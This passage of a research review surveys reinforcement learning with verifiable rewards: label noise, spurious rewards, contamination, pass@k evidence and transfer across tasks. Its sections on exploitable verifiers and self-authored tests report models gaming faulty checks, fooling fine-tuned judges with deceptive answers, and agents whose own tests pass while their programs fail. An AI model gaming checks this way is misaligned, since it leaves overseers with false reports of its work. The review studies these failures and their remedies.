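Some earlier studies reported that models learn almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of the supposedly wrong labels in one of these studies were correct. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic matcher had marked wrong, but 8 of the 20 that Zhu and Kang examined were correct. They used GPT-5 Pro, a second matching stage and manual checks to find the correct answers, and removed 16.4% of the data. This left 12,769 problems, each labelled with a wrong answer from the model.

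On such a problem the verifier rejects every right answer, so ρ⁻ = 1 and J = −ρ⁺. It accepts exactly one mistake, so J becomes more negative as the model makes that mistake more often.

Zhu and Kang trained the same model separately on these labels and on correct ones. With the wrong labels, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. During training, it earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, but the higher reward is partly a result of the design, because every wrong label was an answer the model had already given.

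Labels drawn at random did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The theory predicts little change, because the model almost never matches a random number and J is close to zero. The drop may come from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a single accidental match in a group of 16 answers an advantage of +3.87 and so pushes the model strongly towards a meaningless answer.

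The average loss across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the labels wrong, five training algorithms more elaborate than GRPO finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. The 3.9-point loss from reversing the verdicts on 40% of questions falls in the same range. This comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ, but it suggests that the results described as "good enough" and "destructive" are closer than the titles imply.

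The strongest practical evidence comes from human labeling errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably help. It assumes that errors are random, and on the mathematics problems it failed even when given the true error rates.

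### Errors that the model can exploit

An error is exploitable if it is a false positive that the model can learn to produce at will. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their models added and subtracted decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the right answer was always known. The researchers built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. Some faults were random, while others made the verifier accept any answer close to the right one or any response that contained a chosen word.

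| Single-attempt accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect verifier | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 50% random false positives | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| 50% random false negatives | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts a word tied to a harmless habit | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts a word tied to a harmful habit | 0.6 | 2.0 |

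When the verifier tolerated near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. It was then accepting nearly everything, J was close to zero and learning stopped. The difference between the two chosen words explains why some models stall and others collapse. The first word usually came at the start of an ordinary worked solution, so rewarding it did little harm to the arithmetic. The second came with code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result.

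Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses containing the pattern, and A\* is the advantage each would have under a perfect verifier. A positive conditional advantage means responses with the pattern are better than average. The experiments consisted of about 60 training runs of OLMo3-7B, each with a verifier made to accept a different three-word phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded out before the model could exploit them.

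The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. Another verifier rejected every response in English, which gave it a false negative rate close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved, though with a delay.

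The faults here are artificial and the task is narrow, though the pattern held across three random seeds for the smaller models and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with a real judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a matcher and had a small judge model reconsider the answers that the matcher rejected. Adding the judge raised the average on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned the judge, which raised its precision on these answers from 68% to 73% and the share of right answers it accepted from 49% to 62%. With this more accurate judge, the best average was only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, rewards rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell.

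Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to exploit. It accepted up to 35.0% of deliberately deceptive answers in the main categories. Another judge, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted at most 1.1%. When Huang and colleagues used that second judge for training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step got most stalled models improving again, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step. Repairing the judge is harder. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which fine-tuning a judge on known exploits cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42, but a new search found other exploits that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

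### Right answers for wrong reasons

A filter that compares only final answers, as STaR's does, lets lucky guesses into the training data. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) added checks on the steps. A program recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people.

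The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the GSM8K training problems, with eight solutions to each. Of the 46,836 solutions with a correct final answer, about 34% failed the extra checks. Zhang ran five rounds of fine-tuning with four ways of choosing the solutions.

| Solutions kept | GSM8K, round 1 (%) | GSM8K, round 3 (%) | GSM8K, round 5 (%) | MATH, round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 41.4 |
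| Majority answer | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Correct final answer | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Correct answer, steps pass | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 51.2 |

The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH. Checking the steps made no difference at first, but it kept the model improving after the other methods had levelled off.

The 34% is not a reliable estimate of how often the reasoning was wrong. The arithmetic check passes a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it detects are correct. It also passes any solution in which it detects no calculations, and about 22% of the solutions with correct answers were of this kind. The check for changing quantities relies on matching words, so it can reject a story in which a number changes for good reason, though a manual audit estimated that few rejections were mistaken. Zhang used one small model and reports no repeated training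 runs. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer is short for a reasoning model, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

The share of solutions with no recognisable calculations fell to 11.6% by round 5, although a model could in principle exploit the automatic pass that such solutions receive. Learned judges of reasoning steps have proved more fragile. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, using such a judge to provide the reward lowered a small model's GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%.

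### Agents that write their own tests

Some self-improving systems keep the model's weights fixed and have the model repeatedly rewrite a program, along with the tests that decide whether to keep each new version. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models edit game-playing programs and their tests over ten rounds for five Atari games. The researchers measured each program's real score separately, under conditions the model never saw, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous move.

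In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random moves. Six of these were Pong programs that lost every point, though random play loses nearly every point too. Others failed more clearly. For example, GPT-5.5's Seaquest program had a perfect score on the model's own tests and scored zero in the game. The hidden conditions make the comparison somewhat harsh, because no model could write tests for changes it did not know about.

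Two rules for improving the tests did not help reliably. One barred the model from weakening them, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, both rules gave lower scores than no rule for four of six models.

The proposed remedy, called SEAL, adds a hidden test that the agent can't edit. If the current program scores *b* on it and the new one scores *c*, the system accepts the new one only if

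$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho\,|b|)$$

where the last term allows for small, possibly accidental losses. (This ρ is a tolerance, unrelated to the error rates.) The agent learns only whether the system accepted its change. On Breakout, SEAL gave higher final scores than no protection for all six models, and on three other games it did so in 9 of 12 cases, with two ties. Telling the agent its hidden test scores made the result worse for five of the six models on Breakout, though results varied widely between runs.

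The outside test appears to contribute less when methods are compared with equal numbers of proposed changes. The average final score on Breakout was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the system used the agent's own tests and went back to the previous version whenever a new one failed them, and 15.4 with SEAL. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came without any outside evidence. The hidden test can also be wrong. In one run it ranked a new version above the previous one even though the real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

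### Is an external signal necessary?

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir et al., 2026) argues that self-training can produce lasting improvement only if something outside the model selects the data, because a model can't tell from within whether its text is true or only consistent. In the experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote code to free storage space on simulated computers and trained on the attempts that succeeded. In the version that kept all earlier data, the average space gained per run rose from about 5 to 26 gigabytes over 12 rounds of training. This is evidence that an outside signal can be enough, but the experiment can't show that one is necessary, because no version had the model choose its training data by its own judgment.

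Guo and colleagues do prove a limit, but it is conditional. Suppose a system decides whether to accept a change using only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that it rejects a harmless change and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the visible evidence for harmless and harmful changes, and the total variation distance, TV, measures how different they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or higher. If harmful changes always look different from harmless ones, TV is 1 and the lower bound on the sum of the error rates is 0. The theorem does not establish how large TV is in practice.

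The theory of J does not require verdicts from an outside source either, because it depends on how accurate they are, not where they come from. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with knights and knaves, the model improved by training on its own verdicts, even though its J as a judge was only 0.10.

Experiments have measured how much models lose without outside verdicts. On those puzzles, self-judgment produced about 60% as much improvement as an answer key, and majority voting eventually collapsed in long runs on large training sets. These results come mostly from small models and mathematics. The loss may be small where a model can carry out a definite check itself, as on the SAT problems.

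## New ability, sharper sampling or familiar data

A model's score can rise after training for three reasons. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. It may more often find solutions it used to find only occasionally. Or the test problems may have been in its pretraining data, and training may have made it better at recalling them.

To tell new ability from better reliability, researchers compare pass@k before and after training, with k large enough to catch rare solutions. To detect familiar data, they use problems written after the model's pretraining, or show the model the start of a test problem and see whether it can write the rest.

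### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve, but often narrows the range of problems they can solve.

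Their most controlled experiment supports a weaker conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms and allowed 256 attempts per problem. On 500 MATH problems, the base model solved 96.2%, and all six trained versions solved slightly more. On 821 harder competition problems, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained versions between 67.0% and 69.7%. The share solved within 256 attempts fell clearly only when training with GRPO continued from 150 to 450 steps on the same 2,000 problems. On the harder test, it fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 25.1% to 28.3%.

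An invented example shows how much one can infer when two pass@k curves cross. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the first 50 problems, a 2% chance for each of the next 30, and no chance for the last 20. Training raises the 20% chance to 80% and lowers the 2% chance to 0.1%. It also raises the chance from zero to 5% for 10 of the last 20 problems.

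| Problems solved (%) | 1 attempt | 8 | 64 | 256 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.6 | 46.1 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Trained model | 40.5 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 66.8 | 90.0 |

The curves cross at about 15 attempts, so the base model solves more problems within 64 or 256 attempts. This doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing new, because the trained model can solve 10 new problems, though they are outnumbered by 30 that it now rarely solves. It can still solve those 30 with more attempts, and the curves cross back at about 1,100.

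### Longer training

Some researchers replied that the pattern appears only in fields such as mathematics, where base models are already well trained, and that longer training on more varied tasks does produce new abilities. Their main evidence was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, with several measures to keep it exploring.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop ProRL, retested these models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model did not, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Luck affects these counts, but if the two models were equally able, it would produce about as many gains as losses.

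Mathematics accounted for only 9 of the 48 gains. On three puzzle tasks, one of them about colouring networks of 20 points, the first version of the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On another colouring task, it solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. Prolonged training extended what the model could solve on a few tasks, but mostly made it find solutions more often on questions the base model could already solve.

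Training does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset by fine-tuning and by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Fine-tuning kept or widened the range of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, produced a model that beat its base at every number of attempts. Such solutions provide outside information that a reward of 1 or 0 does not contain.

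### Right answers by guesswork

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model all the way to 1,024 attempts.

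Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, the figure was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which a trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems. The dispute is therefore only partly about guessing, and the results seem to depend on the model and the task.

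Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the probability that flawed reasoning does, and *q* the share of responses with sound reasoning. In large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound reasoning}, \qquad -\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

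where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference α − β is Youden's index, J, for an answer key used as a check on reasoning. With α = 0.95, β = 0.25 and *q* = 0.2, the advantages are +1.15 and −0.29, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But that is compatible with sharpening, since training can reinforce only reasoning that the model already produces. If none of the sampled responses to a problem is sound, the formula gives no reason to expect a sound one later.

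### A test without guessing or a teacher

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, chose a task in which neither faulty checking nor a stronger model could confound the result. The model sees two examples of a text before and after a change, such as a reformatted date, and writes a short program that makes the change. An interpreter runs the program on further examples and checks whether the outputs match exactly. Strozzi started with a version of Qwen3-4B already fine-tuned for the task and trained it on its own correct programs in two rounds of STaR.

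| Tasks solved (%) | 8 attempts, before | 8 attempts, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set | 46.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder set | 38.0 | 46.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The starting model overtook the trained one in all four training runs, on both sets. Strozzi concludes that self-training concentrates probability on fewer solutions, which fits the almost unchanged pass@32 in the knights-and-knaves experiment. Strozzi also argues that the true margin must be at least as big at very large k as at k = 64. That doesn't follow, because the trained model would also solve more with further attempts, as in the invented example.

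The experiment also shows that a small sample can easily make an existing ability look new. According to Strozzi, ProRL's developers pointed to problems that the base model never solved. Here, too, some types of task went from none solved to some solved after training. But each of these types had at most five tasks, and the starting model had solved 5% to 38% of tasks of the same types in larger samples.

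Training on one problem can change a model's answers to others. Strozzi therefore goes too far in arguing that a loop of this kind could not have produced new abilities even in principle, on the grounds that it trains only on programs the model can already write. Two rounds with one small model are enough to show that sharpening happened, but they don't rule out other effects from longer training.

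### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with true rewards. Rewarding any answer in the required format added 13.8 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1, though some of those labels may have been right, as Zhu and Kang found in a similar dataset. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families gained little from these spurious rewards or got worse.

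A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned that from the rewards. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a batch of updates can move a token's probability, for example to within 20% of its old value. Once the probability passes a limit, only updates that push it back still count. A token with a probability of 90% can fall below its lower limit of 72% but can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping can only bias its probability upward. Random updates otherwise cancel out on average, so training with random rewards makes a model's strongest habits stronger. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose consistently.

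One such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, which the model cannot run. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, and these were right far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised that share to as much as 95.6%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

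### Memorised problems

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5.

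This is strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. To test whether contamination also explains the gains from random rewards, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, a test written after the models' training data, rewards other than the true ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

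The evidence that memory caused the gains is weaker than the evidence of contamination. The arithmetic problems were new, but they also required long calculations with many decimal places, and writing code without running it may not help much with those. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which stored answers alone can't explain.

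Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the training prompts were strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions produced sharply different results in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 as well as Qwen2.5-7B, so the prompt seems to elicit a useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. The explanations are compatible, because clipping could strengthen both a habit of writing code and a tendency to recall answers.

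Whichever explanation is right, results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on older benchmarks are weak evidence about learning from verdicts unless they are compared with a run that used random rewards. This applies to both S2R's gain on MATH and TTRL's gain on AIME 2024.

### Gains by an untrained model

Luck in sampling can also look like new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average. It has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in a first test. If it is then tested again without any training in between, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

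In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. They tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second test, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first. One current measure counts a problem as new ability if the base model never solved it and the trained model solved it at least once. By that measure, the model showed new ability on 28% of the problems it had missed in the first test, even though it had learned nothing between tests.

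Requiring two correct answers instead of one rules out all seven problems, since each had been answered correctly only once. But when Xu and colleagues compared 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model with one another, 5.8% of the missed problems across the 110 comparisons still passed this stricter test. They therefore pooled all 1,408 attempts per problem and used an exact statistical test, corrected for the number of problems, to check whether a trained model's success rate was higher by more than chance would explain. The test found no gains when they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model.

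They then trained versions of Qwen3-8B for three rounds on the same stream of problems, keeping about 250 solutions in the first round. Two methods kept the model's own solutions that matched either the majority answer or the answer key. A third used correct solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model.

| Training | Change in accuracy, by run (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Improved among the 22 that the base model rarely or never solves |
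|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, answer key (STaR) | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Larger model's solutions | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Very little of the apparent new ability from self-training holds up under the exact test, which leaves at most two problems per run. By the older measure, STaR appeared to bring 32% of the problems the base model had missed within its range, and majority voting 17% to 36%. But comparing the untrained model with itself gave 0% to 36% by the same measure. Most of the other improvements were on problems that the base model already solved more often, which is what sharpening would produce.

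The third method used the same answer-key filter as STaR but also trained on text from a larger model. That text is the likelier cause of its success, although Xu and colleagues describe the filter as the only difference between the methods. Even for the third method, the evidence for wholly new ability is inconclusive. On the 10 problems that the base model never solved in 1,408 attempts, training on the larger model's solutions led to gains on five and self-training to gains on two, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments also used only one base model and about 270 training steps, so they can't rule out the effects claimed for ProRL.

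Average scores can also hide losses on individual problems. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 MATH problems chosen because the model sometimes solved them. But 106 of those problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with a median of 8 for the untrained model.

### Controls for a credible claim

Gains from training should be measured against the best score the model can reach without it. In their contamination study, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few solved examples in the prompt.

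Two control runs, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the format, show how much the model improves without feedback on which answers are correct. Repeating the experiment with a second model family shows whether the result is specific to the first. The test problems should be newer than the pretraining data or generated by a program.

To claim a new ability, researchers also need to report pass@k at large k for both models, list the problems gained and lost, and check the reasoning wherever a model could guess the answer. They need to run the same evaluation several times on an untrained copy. In Xu and colleagues' data, estimates of the false-gain rate under the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% with only four baseline evaluations, and it took nine to get consistently within two percentage points of the estimate from all 11. They recommend at least three training runs,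 because the same majority-vote method raised accuracy in two runs and lowered it in the third.

Researchers should also record answer length. In one comparison, a model trained on a larger model's solutions picked up its wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Benchmarks count those answers as wrong, so the study's most effective method at first seemed to harm performance the most.

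## From mathematics training to code and other reasoning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one model's HumanEval score by 54 points and lowered another's by 46. Results differ this much partly because researchers start from different models and score answers differently. They also test transfer on tasks that vary widely in how closely they resemble the training problems. Harder problems of the same kind, such as logic puzzles with more people, are the most similar. Programming is less similar, though a program can still check the answers. Medical questions need knowledge that mathematics problems don't contain, and requests for advice have no single right answer.

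### A transfer index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a Transferability Index, which divides a model's improvement on other tasks by its improvement in mathematics. For a group *g* of benchmarks, B_g, they average the relative gains and then take the ratio:

$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},\qquad \mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

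Here R_b is the score on benchmark *b* before training (base) or after it (model). The table shows the calculation for Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The last four benchmarks cover conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative gain |
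|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% |
| *Average, mathematics* | | | *+176%* |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% |
| *Average, non-reasoning tasks* | | | *+52%* |

The index is 100 × 0.516/1.759 = 29.3, and any value above zero counts as positive transfer. But most of the index comes from CoQA, where the model started so low that an 18-point gain is a 182% relative improvement. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

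Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also mislead, so raw scores are safer for comparing studies. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned two other versions of the model. One lost an average of 65% on the non-reasoning tasks and has an index of −41. The other lost 45%, but its index is −250 because it had improved by only 18% in mathematics.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 released reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics more consistently than those fine-tuned on worked solutions. Because released models differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They fine-tuned the other two on correct solutions by the larger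 Qwen3-32B, one on solutions written with its long reasoning mode and the other on solutions written without it.

| Score (%) | Before | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
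| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The experiment changed both the training method and the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning used the model's own answers, while fine-tuning used text from another model. The losses may therefore come from imitating unfamiliar text rather than from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning the model on its own accepted solutions, as in STaR, would have separated these two possible causes.

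Some of the losses also look like problems with answer format. HaluEval normally asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model's score of 2.3% suggests that it was no longer giving answers the scoring program could read.

Huan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that fine-tuning disturbs the model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does. Their measurements support this for mathematics, where the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and about 20 after fine-tuning. On the non-reasoning tasks, however, the shifts were similar, at 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after fine-tuning on long reasoning, although average scores were 53.2% and 21.1% respectively. Shifts of similar size can evidently leave performance intact or severely reduce it.

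Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that whether fine-tuning on mathematics harms other abilities depends partly on the style of the solutions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on short solutions mixed with ordinary conversations. The model scored 72.4% on GSM8K, compared with 40.7% for a version trained on conversations alone, but it did worse than that version on six of eight general reasoning tests.

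They also tested LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions. Relative to its starting scores, it improved by 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on LogiQA, a logic test. Its answers in other fields also became longer, which suggests that the fine-tuning led it to reason at length outside mathematics too. LIMO started from a much larger, instruction-tuned model and used far less data, so solution style may not be the only cause.

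### Neighbouring problems

Transfer is most reliable when the new problems resemble the training problems. Training on small knights-and-knaves puzzles improved accuracy on larger ones, and reinforcement learning on multiplication carried over to longer numbers. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer to kinds of task that the model had not trained on. Its library has more than 100 programs that generate problems and check answers, so the test problems can always differ from the training problems.

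Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. In games it rose from zero to 3.3%, which they interpret as a new ability, but this is only about five correct answers across three runs of 50 problems.

Training on one category could also improve accuracy in others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Training on algebra had a smaller effect on algorithmic tasks, raising accuracy from 13.5% to 20.7%. It barely affected games, and accuracy on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, fell from 6.5% to 4.2%.

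A model's earlier training seems to matter as much as the problems it is later trained on. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics categories. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many MATH problems in pretraining, so the Qwen model may have had more existing knowledge to recover. On GSM8K, each model gained only 0.5 points. The GSM8K prompt included eight solved examples and the MATH prompt had none, so part of Qwen's gain on MATH may have come from learning to present its answers properly without examples.

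Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also think pretraining explains why mathematics improves so easily. In *When Domains Interact*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one field at a time.

| Training field | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on knights and knaves | Gain on other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
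| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics helped little with the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics and few such puzzles in pretraining, so almost any training could bring out its mathematical ability. They did not examine the pretraining data, and the same pattern could appear if the model had only learned to finish its answers in the right format.

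### From mathematics to programs

Two studies give comparable figures for short Python exercises. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics or on Countdown, the number puzzle. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained three other models on MATH with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how each score changed.

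| Starting model | Training | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Yin) | MATH | 58.5 → 82.9 | 44.1 → 61.1 |
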